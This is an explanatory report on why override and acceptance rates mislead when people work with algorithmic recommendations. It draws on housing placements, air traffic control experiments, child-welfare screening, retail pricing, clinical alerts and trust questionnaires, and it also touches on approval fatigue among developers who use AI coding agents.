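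With unlimited overrides, she would act on every disagreement. With a budget, she has to consider what else she could do with each override. Let *W*(*t*, *k*) be the total gain she can expect from *t* remaining cases when she has *k* overrides left. If she overrides the current case, she gets *G* now and keeps *k* − 1 overrides for the other *t* − 1 cases. If she accepts the recommendation, she keeps all *k*. So when she disagrees, she should override if

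*G* ≥ *W*(*t* − 1, *k*) − *W*(*t* − 1, *k* − 1)

The right-hand side is a threshold equal to the value of saving the override. It is high when she has many cases ahead and few overrides left, and zero once she has enough overrides for the current case and every later one. When *G* is positive but below the threshold, she disagrees with the recommendation but deliberately accepts it.

#### Why larger stakes don't change the rate

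Pokharel and colleagues prove that, in their model, multiplying all the stakes by the same amount does not change how often caseworkers override allocations.

Suppose every household's benefit becomes ten times as large. The gain from each override and the value of saving an override for later both become ten times as large too. The caseworker chooses by comparing the two, so her choice stays the same.

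The proof works backwards from the end. When no cases remain, an unused override is worth nothing, whatever the stakes. With *t* cases left, *W*(*t*, *k*) is the average of the larger of two quantities: *W*(*t* − 1, *k*), which she gets by waiting, and *G* + *W*(*t* − 1, *k* − 1), which she gets by overriding. If *G* and the later values are all ten times as large, the larger quantity is too, and so is its average. Repeating this step covers every earlier case. The threshold is a difference between two *W* values, so it grows tenfold along with *G*, and the chance that *G* reaches it stays the same.

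Adding a fixed amount to every household's benefit also has no effect, because *G* depends only on the difference between two benefits. The theorem therefore covers any change that stretches or shifts the distribution of benefits while keeping its shape.

#### Two cases and one override

The simplest version has two cases and one override (*T* = 2, *K* = 1). Suppose each household's benefit follows an exponential distribution with mean *m*, so small benefits are more common than large ones. The difference between two such benefits is positive half the time, and when it is positive, it also follows an exponential distribution with mean *m*.

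If the caseworker saves her override for the second case, she will use it on any disagreement, because she has nothing left to save it for. Her expected gain from doing so is half of *m*, and this is her threshold in the first case. The chance that an exponential gain exceeds half its mean is *e*^(−1/2), or about 0.607. This gives:

chance of overriding the first case = 0.5 × 0.607 ≈ 0.303

chance of overriding the second case = (1 − 0.303) × 0.5 ≈ 0.348

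| | First case | Second case | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagrees with the recommendation | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Overrides it | 30.3% | 34.8% | 32.6% |
| Disagrees but accepts it | 19.7% | 15.2% | 17.4% |

The caseworker disagrees with 50% of recommendations but overrides only about 33%. She accepts the rest of those she disagrees with, either because the disagreement seems too minor to use her override on or because she has already used it. A manager who treated every acceptance as agreement would report about 67% agreement when the true figure was 50%.

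The mean benefit, *m*, has dropped out of both calculations, but it affects how much each silent disagreement matters. In the first case, the caseworker might forgo a gain of ten days if *m* is one extra month of stable housing, or a hundred days if *m* is ten months. The override rate is 33% either way, so a manager can't use it to tell which office is forgoing more.

An override form would have a different effect, because filling it in takes ten minutes whether the stakes are large or small. Suppose the caseworker has no budget but finds the form worth filling in only when the benefit of overriding is more than half of *m*. She then overrides 30.3% of recommendations. If all the benefits become ten times as large and the form stays the same, the rate rises to 0.5 × *e*^(−0.05), or 47.6%. If an office's override rate rises with the stakes, paperwork might therefore be deterring overrides,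 whereas if the rate stays the same, staff might be rationing them. This comparison works only if staff disagree equally often at both levels of stakes.

#### When a few cases matter far more than the rest

The shape of the benefit distribution affects the override rate. If most benefits are modest but a few are very large, a caseworker has good reason to wait. Pokharel and colleagues simulated the two-case problem with lognormal benefits, which can have a long tail of large values. The caseworker overrode the first case about 32% of the time when the spread was narrow and about 20% when it was wide.

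Their results imply overall override rates of about 33% and 30%, since a caseworker who saves her override often uses it in the second case. She disagrees with half the recommendations in both versions. The wider spread mainly affects the timing of her overrides, so an evaluator who looked only at the first half of the log would overestimate the difference between the two caseworkers.

The override rate can understate disagreement much more in a longer series of cases. The researchers also simulated 20 cases with 5 overrides available, where the rate cannot exceed 25% although the caseworker still disagrees with half the recommendations. Disagreement is more frequent if several households compete for each place. With ten households whose benefits are unrelated to their vulnerability, the most vulnerable one has a one-in-ten chance of benefiting most, so the caseworker would disagree with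 the default 90% of the time.

Real offices rarely have such a precise budget. The model also assumes that caseworkers know the gain in each case and that gains are independent across cases. It shows how someone with limited discretion could sensibly keep quiet about a disagreement, but we would need data to know whether caseworkers actually behave this way.

### Placements in St. Louis

Pokharel and colleagues compared the model with records of homelessness placements in St. Louis from 2008 to 2014. No algorithm was in use then, and caseworkers relied on their professional judgement. The researchers therefore trained a short decision tree to predict placements from 34 facts about each household, such as age, income and disability, and used its predictions as the default. They counted an override whenever the actual placement differed from the prediction.

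An override in this study is thus a departure from what caseworkers usually did, not a rejection of advice that somebody saw. The rate was 21.3% among households whose predicted and actual placements were both emergency shelter or transitional housing. Other reconstructions of the default gave rates of 23.4% with the simplest version of the tree, 19.7% with the most detailed version and 18.8% with a more complex kind of model.

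The table gives odds ratios from their main analysis. The odds of an override are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and an odds ratio above 1 means higher odds. For example, if the usual override rate is 21%, an odds ratio of 1.244 would raise it to about 25%.

| Condition | Any override | Shelter to transitional housing | Transitional housing to shelter |
|---|---|---|---|
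| Each extra exit from shelter in the previous week | 0.995* | 0.971 | 1.026 |
| Each extra exit from transitional housing in the previous week | 0.995* | 1.021* | 0.952 |
| Monday, compared with Tuesday to Friday | 1.244 | 1.140* | 1.241 |
| Weekend, compared with Tuesday to Friday | 0.762 | 0.813* | 0.639 |

\* The 95% confidence interval includes 1, so the data are compatible with no association.

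When more households left transitional housing and freed places there, caseworkers were less likely to move someone down to a shelter. An increase of about 4.4 exits a week, which is a typical variation, was associated with 19% lower odds of such a move. This fits the model, in which a caseworker with more places to give away has a lower threshold for using one. But, as Pokharel and colleagues acknowledge, it also fits any other theory in which caseworkers use their discretion differently when places are scarce.

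The association also depends on how exits were counted. Using the previous full calendar week instead of the previous seven days gave an odds ratio of 0.985 for moving someone down after an exit from transitional housing, with a confidence interval that included 1. Only one of the four links between exits and overrides in a particular direction remained clear. Caseworkers moved fewer people up to transitional housing after more exits from shelter.

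The Monday result is harder to interpret. In the model, caseworkers use overrides early when gains are fairly uniform, because waiting is unlikely to bring a much better opportunity. A high rate on Mondays might mean that caseworkers' discretion is renewed each week and they gradually use it up. But the rest of the week doesn't fit this explanation well. Compared with Monday, the odds of an override were 32% lower on Thursday but only 13% lower on Friday, and the Friday figure was compatible with no difference.

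Mondays may bring different cases. Fewer staff work at weekends, so some households wait until Monday, and Pokharel and colleagues suggest that these households may be in worse shape than those who arrive on a typical weekday. Caseworkers might then disagree with the usual placement more often. More cases alone would not raise the override rate, because the total would rise along with the overrides. The researchers also tested whether overrides became more closely tied to the remaining places as the fiscal year went on, as they might under a budget, and found no evidence of this. They treat the calendar patterns as descriptive.

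The reconstructed default may also be wrong. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the short tree scored 0.761 at predicting who went to a shelter, while a more complex model scored 0.943. The researchers take this gap as a sign that departures from the tree follow consistent patterns. It could also mean that some of the "overrides" were caseworkers following a routine too complicated for the tree. The main odds ratios changed little with trees of other depths, which makes the patterns more credible but doesn't show that the caseworkers thought they were overriding anything.

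The St. Louis data are therefore weak evidence that caseworkers ration overrides, and they can't show how many disagreements went unrecorded. But they give evaluators a reason to record how many places were free when someone accepted a recommendation.

### Approving without examining the case

The caseworker in the model examines every case and knows when she disagrees, but many real acceptances come from people who haven't examined the case closely enough to know whether they disagree. Workload alone can make this unavoidable. An officer who needs six minutes to examine a recommendation can examine at most 80 in an eight-hour day. If the software gives her 200, at least 120 of them (60%) will go through without proper examination. A shorter queue would let her examine a larger share of them, but more courage or authority would not.

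Habit can have the same effect even when she has time. After confirming fifty good recommendations, she may click on the fifty-first before reading it. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) discuss this as "approval fatigue", in which people who repeatedly approve requests stop paying close attention to them. They argue from earlier research and focus on AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, but a housing officer with a long list of recommendations does similar work to the people who approve agents' requests.

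Two of the biases they describe affect people who do examine the case. Automation bias is a tendency to accept a system's suggestions even when they are wrong. Anchoring makes people more likely to agree with a decision if they see it before forming their own. Suppose an officer would have chosen household B after reading all the files. Because the software has recommended household A, she starts with A's file, finds good reasons to house them, and confirms the recommendation, which she now sincerely agrees with.

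In the override equation, habit and workload increase *u*, the share of recommendations that nobody examined. Automation bias can reduce *d*, the share that staff disagree with, by changing their judgement before they act. If an evaluator asked the officer about household A, she would truthfully say that she agreed. Only a two-step workflow, in which she chose before seeing the recommendation, would show that she had been leaning towards B.

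#### A parallel from software development

Software developers who use AI agents face a similar flow of requests. The agent asks for permission to change a file or run a command, and the developer approves or refuses. These approvals raise the same question of whether the person read what they approved, although this isn't allocation and the developer usually set the task.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed another 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026). Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third (33.6%) said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said careful review would defeat the purpose of a fast tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

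Salerno and colleagues also cite a 93% approval rate for permission requests among users of Claude Code, a coding agent. This is close to the housing manager's 94% and just as ambiguous. The researchers warn designers not to treat repeated approval as a stable preference, because it may reflect habit, fatigue or a deadline. Their evidence comes from volunteers describing their own behaviour, so the percentages may be quite inaccurate. People may be reluctant to admit that they approve things unread, or may not notice that they do.

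In the same survey, 76.6% also said they checked requests more closely when the agent wanted to write or delete something or gain extra privileges. If housing officers behave similarly, they will examine recommendations to end someone's placement more often than recommendations to extend it. An overall override rate would then be weak evidence about the routine cases, where most of the unexamined approvals would be.

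### Signs of hidden disagreement in a log

An evaluator can use an ordinary log to help decide which accepted recommendations to audit, but the log can't prove that staff disagreed with any of them.

Very short review times are the most obvious sign of careless approval. An officer who confirms an allocation four seconds after opening a six-page file has not read the file on that occasion, but she may have read it in another system or interviewed the household that morning. She may also have worked through a printed list and then confirmed forty cases in a row, which would look the same in the log as forty careless approvals. Long review times don't prove care either, because she may have left the file open while she was away from her desk.

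Comparing the times for accepted and overridden cases can also mislead, because filling in the override form usually makes overrides take longer even if the officer spends the same time thinking. It is better to measure the time from opening the case to the first click on "confirm" or "override". If an officer usually takes three minutes to begin an override and four seconds to confirm, she may be examining only the cases that look odd at first glance, or the cases she confirms may be easier.

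An override rate that falls as the queue grows is also suspicious. Suppose officers override 8% of recommendations on quiet days and 3% on busy ones. On the busy days they may be examining fewer cases, or noticing just as many mistakes and letting them go. But the busy days might follow the opening of a new block of flats, when the software has more homes to choose from and makes better matches. Temporary staff might also handle more of the cases on those days and have less authority to change them. Comparing similar cases handled by the same officer on quiet and busy days would rule out some of these explanations.

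Override rates that change with capacity, as in St. Louis, could mean that staff act on disagreements only when a place is free. But a free place can also change which allocation is right. If five flats are empty, giving one to a moderately vulnerable household deprives nobody in greater need, so an officer may disagree with a recommendation for a hostel room that she would have supported the week before. Capacity can also limit her options, since she can't move someone into a flat if none is available.

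A sudden drop in overrides after the office lengthens the override form or starts requiring a supervisor's consent is stronger evidence, especially if the software and the caseload stay the same. It suggests that staff are less willing to act on their disagreement, since a longer form gives them no reason to think the recommendations have improved. But staff might have made the lost overrides for convenience while agreeing with the recommendation, in which case *s* fell in the equation, not *a*. The reasons staff gave for their overrides before the change might help to show which one fell.

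When overrides cluster at the end of a month, officers may have been saving them, as a caseworker in the budget model would if a few cases mattered far more than the rest. The cluster might also reflect tenancies that start on the first of the month, or a supervisor who signs all the requests on the last Friday. If officers do have a monthly allowance, the cluster should move when the office changes the date the allowance resets.

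Finally, staff may change a recommendation without overriding it. In the Polish job centres, clerks had to fit an unemployed person's account of their main obstacle to work into one of 22 predefined answers, which fed into the score. AlgorithmWatch mentions that decisions might sometimes be adjusted to meet the person's expectations. A clerk who disliked the first result could, in principle, choose a different answer and run the score again, and the log would record an acceptance. Repeated edits just before an acceptance would suggest this, but a clerk might also make them to correct a typing mistake or because she had just learned that the person had a bad back.

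## When people override allocations without rejecting the system

People sometimes override a recommendation that matches what they would have done themselves. The clearest evidence comes from air traffic control, where researchers showed controllers their own earlier decisions, presented as advice from a machine. The controllers rejected about a quarter of this advice.

Keeping aircraft apart isn't allocation, but the researchers knew how each controller had solved the same problem without advice, and an ordinary override log doesn't record that.

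### Controllers who rejected their own solutions

*Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies* (Westin, Borst and Hilburn, 2013) first reported the experiment, and *Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017) describes it in full. Sixteen controllers in Ireland worked through short simulated scenarios, each with two aircraft on course to pass too close to each other. In the first week they solved these conflicts unaided, by changing an aircraft's heading, speed or both.

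In the fourth week, the controllers worked with what they believed was an automated adviser. Half of its advice replayed the controller's own solution to the same conflict, and the other half came from a colleague who had solved it differently but safely. The researchers had rotated the traffic patterns and renamed the entry and exit points, and the controllers said afterwards that they had not recognised their own solutions. They had 15 seconds to accept or reject each piece of advice, and could do something else if they rejected it. After each scenario, they also rated how far they agreed with the advice on a scale from 1 to 100.

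| | Own earlier solution | Colleague's solution |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 75.0% | 56.6% |
| Agreement rating (standardised; average is 0) | +0.23 | −0.23 |
| Response time | 4.9 seconds | 5.9 seconds |
| Response time when accepting | 4.4 seconds | 5.0 seconds |
| Response time when rejecting | 6.0 seconds | 7.2 seconds |

Accounts of the experiment differ slightly on the main result, which is how many of the 256 replays controllers rejected. TU Delft's *MUFASA 2*, a summary of the follow-up project, reports 61 (23.8%), whereas Westin reports 64 (25%). The calculations below use Westin's figure because it fits the reported total of 337 acceptances among 512 pieces of advice.

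Controllers accepted advice more often, rated it higher and responded to it faster when it was their own solution from a few weeks earlier. But 64 of the 175 pieces of advice they rejected (37%) were also their own solutions. If an evaluator had taken every rejection as a sign that the controller would have solved the conflict differently, the evaluator would probably have been wrong in those 64 cases.

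### Inconsistency or dislike of advice?

TU Delft offers two explanations. Controllers may solve the same conflict differently on different days, or they may resist advice from any source, including a colleague.

Westin tested the first explanation using solutions from the unaided sessions, in which each controller faced four conflicts four times each. A controller counted as consistent if they used the same approach at least three times out of four. In three of the conflicts, most of the 16 controllers were consistent about which aircraft should pass ahead (15, 13 and 16 controllers), but in the second conflict only 7 were. Controllers were much less consistent about how to achieve this. In the second conflict, only one regularly chose the same aircraft, type of instruction and direction.

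The replays reproduced exactly these details. A controller who had turned one aircraft right in the first week might have preferred to turn the other one left in the fourth, and would then have seen her own earlier solution when she now preferred a different one. Inconsistency can't be the whole explanation, though. The controller must also care which solution she gets, since someone who varies between two may be happy with either.

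Two features of the experiment may have made controllers more likely to reject both kinds of advice. They always worked unaided first, so some may have found better solutions by the time they saw the replays. The researchers also told them that the advice would always resolve the conflict but might not be the best solution, and encouraged them to look for solutions they preferred. Neither feature would explain why controllers rejected their colleagues' solutions more often than their own.

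There is little evidence that controllers dislike advice in general. In a second experiment, Westin gave five experienced controllers advice labelled as coming from either a human controller or an automated system, and they accepted 19 of 20 pieces. In a questionnaire afterwards, they slightly preferred the human adviser and thought its solutions were more like their own, even though both advisers offered the same solutions. Some also said they had accepted advice they disagreed with. Five controllers are too few to rule out a general dislike of advice, but these results give no reason to assume one.

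A third experiment tested whether controllers had misunderstood the advice. Nine trainees used either a basic display or one that showed more about how the aircraft would move relative to each other. They accepted 72% of the advice with each display. They accepted 14 of 18 solutions in their own style and 12 of 18 in someone else's.

#### Personalised advice in a later study

A larger follow-up in 2022 makes it harder to treat a person's past decisions as a record of what they want. In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues analysed data from 32 controllers in Italy and Sweden. Each controller received advice based on their own past solutions, advice based on the group's, and advice that an algorithm had optimised without using any controller's solutions.

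In one of the Italian scenarios, controllers tended to accept the optimised advice unchanged but make small changes to the personalised advice. They also rated the optimised advice as closer to how they would have solved the conflict. In one of the Swedish scenarios the pattern was the opposite, and controllers often altered the optimised advice. Westin and colleagues point out that the optimised advice differed greatly between the two countries. The researchers also had only six samples of each controller's solutions to a given conflict, and most controllers had varied which aircraft they turned, in which direction, or how much space they left.

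Controllers generally responded more favourably to the optimised advice if their usual margin between aircraft was close to the one it used. Explaining the margin on screen did not make controllers more accepting overall, and it may have helped those who wanted a different margin to notice the mismatch.

This study also recorded how controllers departed from the advice, as well as whether they accepted it. A controller could "nudge" the advice by changing the heading slightly, turn the aircraft the other way, or change its altitude instead. An ordinary log might record a five-degree nudge and a completely different solution the same way.

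### Overriding a recommendation one agrees with

The recommendations in the replay experiment were solutions the controllers had previously chosen themselves. If the controllers still agreed with all of them, *d* is zero and *s*, the chance that someone overrides a recommendation they agree with, is 25%.

But agreement means the controller's current judgement of the case, not their judgement a few weeks earlier. If controllers had changed their minds on 25% of the replays and rejected all of those, *s* would be zero. If they had changed their minds on 10% and rejected all of those, the other 15% they rejected would be advice they still agreed with, and *s* would be 15/90, or about 17%. So 25% is an upper limit on *s* in this experiment, provided that controllers were at least as likely to reject advice they disagreed with as advice they agreed with. The agreement ratings don't determine *s*,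 because the published averages combine accepted and rejected advice.

The value of *s* also depends on the setting. By the same reasoning, *s* can't be more than 6% in the housing office where staff override 6% of recommendations. The controllers could reject advice with one click, and the researchers had invited them to look for something better. A housing officer who has to fill in a form to override an allocation has much less reason to replace one she thinks is fine.

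For an evaluator, it may not matter much whether the controllers changed their minds or overrode advice they still agreed with. In either case, people would still sometimes override software that perfectly copied their past decisions. Suppose a housing officer decides the same 100 anonymised cases twice, three months apart, and makes the same choice in 85. If the software had recommended her first set of choices, she might have overridden 15 of them the second time. An override rate of 20% would then be only five percentage points higher than her own inconsistency could produce. Without measuring that inconsistency, the manager might spend months trying to fix software whose recommendations already match the officer's decisions about as often as her own decisions would match if she repeated them.

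A single override is even weaker evidence that an officer rejects the system. It shows that she preferred another option enough to act on it that time, but she might have confirmed the same recommendation on another day.

### Overrides that draw on information the software lacks

An officer who trusts the software may still override it because she has information it lacks, for example that a man with a walking frame is moving in with his daughter.

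A technical fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers see whether people notice when a system is working from bad data. Staff on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. This is partly an allocation decision, because the agency has limited resources for investigations. From August 2016, a tool showed staff a risk score from 1 to 20. If it estimated a very high risk that a child would be removed from home, it flagged the case for mandatory investigation, and staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

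For a time, the tool calculated some scores from wrong inputs, often because a database query wrongly returned zero. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova later calculated the correct scores and compared them with the ones staff had seen (*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, 2020). Their data cover 11,802 reports through the end of 2017, including some from before the tool was in use.

Staff investigated 66% of the cases that the tool flagged and overrode the other 34%. They investigated 57% of the cases flagged by mistake and overrode the other 43%. The 34% includes these mistaken flags, so the override rate for correct flags must have been below 34%.

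Staff were better at spotting scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, compared with around 30% of the others. These extra investigations seem to have been worthwhile, since after investigators visited, the agency provided services in more than half of the cases with underestimated scores but in only 15% of the others.

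Overrides rose when the recommendations got worse, which is the kind of evidence the manager in the housing office would need for what Jacobs and Wallach call hypothesis validity. The rise doesn't show that staff knew the scores were wrong. They could still hear the call and look up the family's records, which may have pointed to a different decision regardless of the score. The "true" score is only what the tool would have shown with the right inputs, and it could itself be a poor guide to whether a child was in danger. Staff still investigated more than half of the cases that the tool had flagged by mistake, although some of those may have deserved investigation for other reasons.

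De-Arteaga and colleagues warn against treating adherence as trust in this setting. A staff member might trust the tool to estimate one kind of risk and still decide against an investigation because another team visited the family last week. The researchers also note that these staff learned to make decisions before the tool existed. It is unclear whether people who had always worked with a score would have caught as many mistakes.

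#### Testing for knowledge outside the data

More recent work offers a way to look for such knowledge when no convenient fault occurs. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) studied a student advising programme at Georgia State University, where an algorithm flagged students at risk and advisers decided what to do for them. The advisers had the same kind of discretion as an officer who overrides a recommendation, although they weren't overriding one themselves.

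The researchers compared students who looked alike in the data available to an algorithm. If advisers used only those data, their choices among these students should be unrelated to how the students later did. If the two were related, the advisers might have known something else. From this comparison, the researchers estimated that advisers had plausibly used outside knowledge in two out of three interventions. The advisers' notes supported this estimate, mentioning money problems, career plans and personal circumstances.

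Schechtman and colleagues stress that passing the test is necessary but not sufficient to show expertise. Advice that helped students would be associated with better results even if advisers had picked the students at random. Similarly, in housing, if households that officers move into flats do better than similar households in hostel rooms, the officers may have chosen well, or the flats may have helped regardless of whom the officers chose.

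### Managers who overrode stock and price decisions

Retailers can measure the value of an override by its effect on profit. Their decisions about stock are a form of allocation. Their pricing decisions also raise the question of whether people who override software are correcting it, though they aren't allocations.

*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports an experiment at a car parts retailer whose merchants could override a stocking tool. Overall, the overrides significantly reduced profit. But the merchants did better than the tool on products whose sales were still growing, and worse on mature and declining ones. One possible reason is that a new product has little sales history for a tool to learn from, so a merchant's own knowledge matters more. A retailer that looked only at the average across all products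 would have had reason to stop all overrides, including the ones that were making money.

#### Old habits at Zara

The fashion retailer Zara gave its managers software that recommended prices for clearance sales. In a 2008 pilot, the software raised clearance revenue by almost 6%. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023), in *Believing in Analytics*, examined the software's wider rollout. In the winter 2010 sales, managers followed 61.0% of recommendations in countries where Zara owned the shops and 46.4% in countries where franchises ran them.

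The managers' overrides followed their earlier pricing habits, although they could have had information about their markets that the software lacked. Before the software arrived, they had cut prices when they expected stock to be left over at the end of the sale, and had merged price groups to reduce the number of decisions. They continued to do both. In the countries with Zara's own shops, each extra week needed to sell the remaining stock was associated with a 2.3% increase in the probability of an override. The software was designed to maximise revenue, which can mean leaving some stock unsold. It typically recommended no further price cut, while the typical manager cut prices by about 20%.

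The managers' pay rose with revenue, so they had good reason to want what the software was designed to achieve. But they seem to have been aiming for a more visible result, such as clearing unsold stock. A manager who marks down a rail of unsold coats may never have considered whether the recommended price would bring in more money. If so, her override is weak evidence of whether she thinks the software works well.

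Zara later changed what managers saw on the screen without changing the method behind the prices. Showing them the expected revenue made no significant difference by itself. When Zara also added a reference point that made the revenue figure easier to interpret, adherence in the franchises rose by 9.5 percentage points. An evaluator who used the override rate to measure the quality of the recommendations would have wrongly concluded that the recommendations had improved.

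#### Blocking overrides at Zalando

At Zalando, a large online fashion retailer, an algorithm sets prices by default and managers can lower them. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) describes two trials in which the company tested these overrides by blocking some of them at random.

The first trial covered 32,000 products in 12 countries and included only changes that a formula predicted would do relatively badly. Blocking these changes raised profit. The second trial covered 650,000 products in eight countries. Blocking every change reduced revenue and had no significant effect on profit, but the changes that the formula predicted would do well increased profit.

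The managers at Zalando were fashion specialists who might spot a trend before it appeared in the sales data. They also had to set the same discount in every country, whereas the algorithm could vary it. Both facts would affect whether an override was a good idea but have little to do with whether a manager accepted the algorithm. During the period studied, managers' changes accounted for about 7% of daily prices. That figure includes overrides that helped the company and others that harmed it, and only the blocked changes show what would have happened without them.

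A housing office could hardly block an officer's decisions at random, since a family might lose a suitable home. But it could still avoid judging all overrides by their average, for example by reviewing overrides for new kinds of applicant separately from those for familiar ones.

### Clinical alerts, where dismissal is easy

In most of these cases, overriding the software meant choosing something else, but a doctor can often dismiss a prescription warning with one click and carry on with what she was doing. Doctors dismiss many of these warnings, including more than four in five dose warnings in the review of 23 studies cited earlier. If staff overrode that share of housing allocations, their manager would probably conclude that they had rejected the system. A doctor who dismisses most alerts may still want them to continue because an occasional one might prevent a serious mistake.

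Researchers therefore assess how many overrides were appropriate, usually by having experts review the patients' records. An override might be appropriate because the patient has taken the two drugs together for years without harm, or because the doctor has already arranged a blood test. The share of appropriate overrides is more informative than the override rate, but it depends on the quality of the alerts as well as the doctor's judgment.

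Suppose two doctors each receive 100 alerts, 70 of them unnecessary. The first dismisses 90 alerts without reading any. The second reads every alert and makes a few mistakes.

| | Unnecessary alerts dismissed | Useful alerts dismissed | Override rate | Share of overrides that were appropriate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor who doesn't read them | 63 | 27 | 90% | 70% |
| Doctor who reads them | 68 | 4 | 72% | 94% |

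Reviewers would call 70% of the first doctor's overrides appropriate, even though she exercised no judgement, because 70% of the alerts were unnecessary. If 95% of allergy alerts and 30% of kidney alerts were unnecessary, her overrides would look excellent for allergies and dangerous for kidneys, even though she made both without thinking. Overrides show judgement only to the extent that the share found appropriate exceeds the share of all alerts that were unnecessary. To find the latter, reviewers would have to examine accepted alerts as well.

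#### Too many alerts, or the same alert again

A doctor might dismiss alerts unread because she has too much to do, or because she has seen the same ones so often that she no longer expects to learn anything from them. Fewer patients or more time would address the workload, but the hospital would have to stop the software from repeating alerts to address the second cause.

An evaluator can separate the effects of workload and repetition by comparing alerts that a doctor sees for the first time with ones she has already seen for the same patient. Workload should make her dismiss more first-time alerts on busy days, while repetition should make her dismiss more repeated alerts even on quiet days. A repeated dismissal can also be sensible. A doctor who decided on Monday that a patient can safely take two drugs together doesn't need to reconsider on Thursday, so counting both dismissals as disagreements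 would count one judgement twice.

The other studies suggest that a heavy workload can either raise or lower override rates. In the replay experiment, controllers accepted 74.6% of advice in complex traffic and 57.0% in simple traffic, perhaps because they had less time to evaluate the advice or think of an alternative. At Zara, managers with more prices to set overrode the software more often in countries with company-owned shops, where they could simplify the work by using the old rule of thumb. Franchise managers with more prices to set overrode it slightly less often, possibly because they left the extra work to the software. People under pressure may do whatever takes the least effort, which for a doctor who sees an alert usually means dismissing it.

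### Overrides as preference data

Developers often train AI systems on preference data, which are records of a person's choice between two options. Overrides look like a free source of these records. When a clinician rejects the software's recommendation and does something else, she seems to show which of the two she prefers. She is also an expert treating a real patient, whereas people who label training data may be neither experts nor responsible for the outcome. By the same argument, a housing office could use its overrides to teach the software which households officers would rather house first.

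A standard way to learn from such choices gives each option a value, *v*, and assumes that people usually choose the option with the higher value:

chance of choosing B over A = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−(*v*_B − *v*_A)))

If officers choose B in three cases out of four, the best estimate of the difference in value is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1. The formula allows for some inconsistency, so the replay result is an objection to relying on a few overrides, not to the method itself. From a single choice of B, the best-fitting difference is infinitely large, because the fit keeps improving as the assumed preference for B gets stronger. Developers can limit the estimate by adding assumptions, but they still can't learn from one override how often the person would have chosen otherwise.

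The replay experiment also shows why a developer can't leave acceptances out of the training data. Controllers accepted their own earlier solutions 192 times and rejected them 64 times. Software trained only on the rejections would treat these solutions as ones controllers disliked, even though they accepted them three times out of four. Adding the acceptances would correct this, but where overriding is burdensome, many acceptances won't reflect a preference either.

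Reflexive dismissal is a worse problem than inconsistent choices. More data can help make an estimate precise when choices are inconsistent, but it doesn't correct the bias from reflexive dismissal. If a doctor dismisses nearly every alert, a million records of her clicks will look like a strong preference for no alert, whether or not the alerts were useful. Software trained on those records would learn to suppress alerts, even when a patient was about to receive a dangerous dose.

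Sincere and careful overrides can also teach the software the wrong rule. When an officer passes over a man because he is moving in with his daughter, the log may record only that the officer chose a younger applicant without a walking frame. After enough such cases, the software might learn to rank people with walking frames lower. At Zara, the managers' overrides would have taught the software to cut prices whenever stock was left over, the habit it was meant to replace.

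So overrides are useful as preference data only when the developer knows something about how people made them. A recorded reason would help to distinguish the case of the man with the daughter from an ordinary disagreement about priority. Another approach is to predict which overrides are worth following, as the formula at Zalando did fairly well. But that formula estimated profit, and a developer who wanted to sort housing overrides the same way would first have to decide what a good allocation is.

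## Asking people by questionnaire, and how their answers are biased

An override log records what officers did, so evaluators who want to know what officers think usually ask them. Most of the questionnaires they use are of four kinds.

| Kind of scale | What people rate | A typical statement, adapted to housing |
|---|---|---|
| Technology acceptance | Whether the system is useful and easy to use, and whether they intend to use it | "The software helps me place households faster" |
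| Trust in automation | Whether they can depend on this particular system | "I can count on the software's recommendations" |
| Propensity to trust | How readily they trust machines in general | "I trust most machines until they let me down" |
| Fairness or satisfaction | A particular allocation, or the way someone made it | "The software considered the right things when it chose this household" |

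People usually answer by choosing a number from 1 to 5 or 1 to 7. The evaluator reverses the answers to negative statements, so that 2 out of 7 for "the software is misleading" becomes 6, and then averages the results.

### What the scales cover

Technology acceptance scales come from a model that Fred Davis developed in the 1980s. In this model, people intend to use a system if they think it will help them in their work and won't take much effort. Questions about intention make less sense where staff have no choice. An officer whose manager requires her to use the software can truthfully say she will use it next month, even if she would be glad to stop. It would be better to ask whether she would keep it if the decision were hers.

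The most widely used trust scale, which Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000, has 12 statements about a particular system. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (McGrath, Lack and colleagues, 2025) lists them all. Five express distrust, such as that the system is deceptive, and seven are meant to express trust, such as that it is dependable. The last of the seven is that the person is familiar with the system, but someone can be familiar with a system without trusting it, as an officer who has spent three years correcting its mistakes might be.

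A newer scale has 19 statements. Those listed in the HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025) concern the system's reliability, but also whether its developers are trustworthy and whether the person already knows similar systems. Expert reviewers for the database criticize Jian and colleagues, who developed the older scale, for testing single words but publishing whole statements without reporting how they turned the words into statements.

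Many trust questionnaires also mix trust with its causes. Kohn and colleagues separate people's willingness to rely on a system from their view of its ability, its integrity and the motives behind it. An officer might rate the software highly on all three and still be unwilling to leave a frail applicant's placement to it.

Propensity scales measure how inclined people are to trust before they have any experience of the system. McGrath and colleagues tested how much this matters by giving 270 people in the United States a short description of a self-driving car, an assistant that recommends phone plans, or an app that diagnoses illnesses. Some read that the system had worked well and others that it had worked badly. People who generally trusted machines also trusted the system more if it had worked well, with correlations between 0.41 and 0.67, but the correlations were close to zero if it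 had worked badly. A general readiness to trust other people made no clear difference in either case. So propensity questions can help an evaluator compare new staff, but they are a poor substitute for asking experienced officers about the software itself.

Researchers often write their own questions about fairness and satisfaction, and use the word "acceptance" loosely. In *Skin-Deep Bias* (2026), a study of job interviews conducted by AI, "acceptance" was the average of three ratings, including whether applicants would do another such interview and whether employers should use AI in hiring. None of the three measured usefulness or ease of use.

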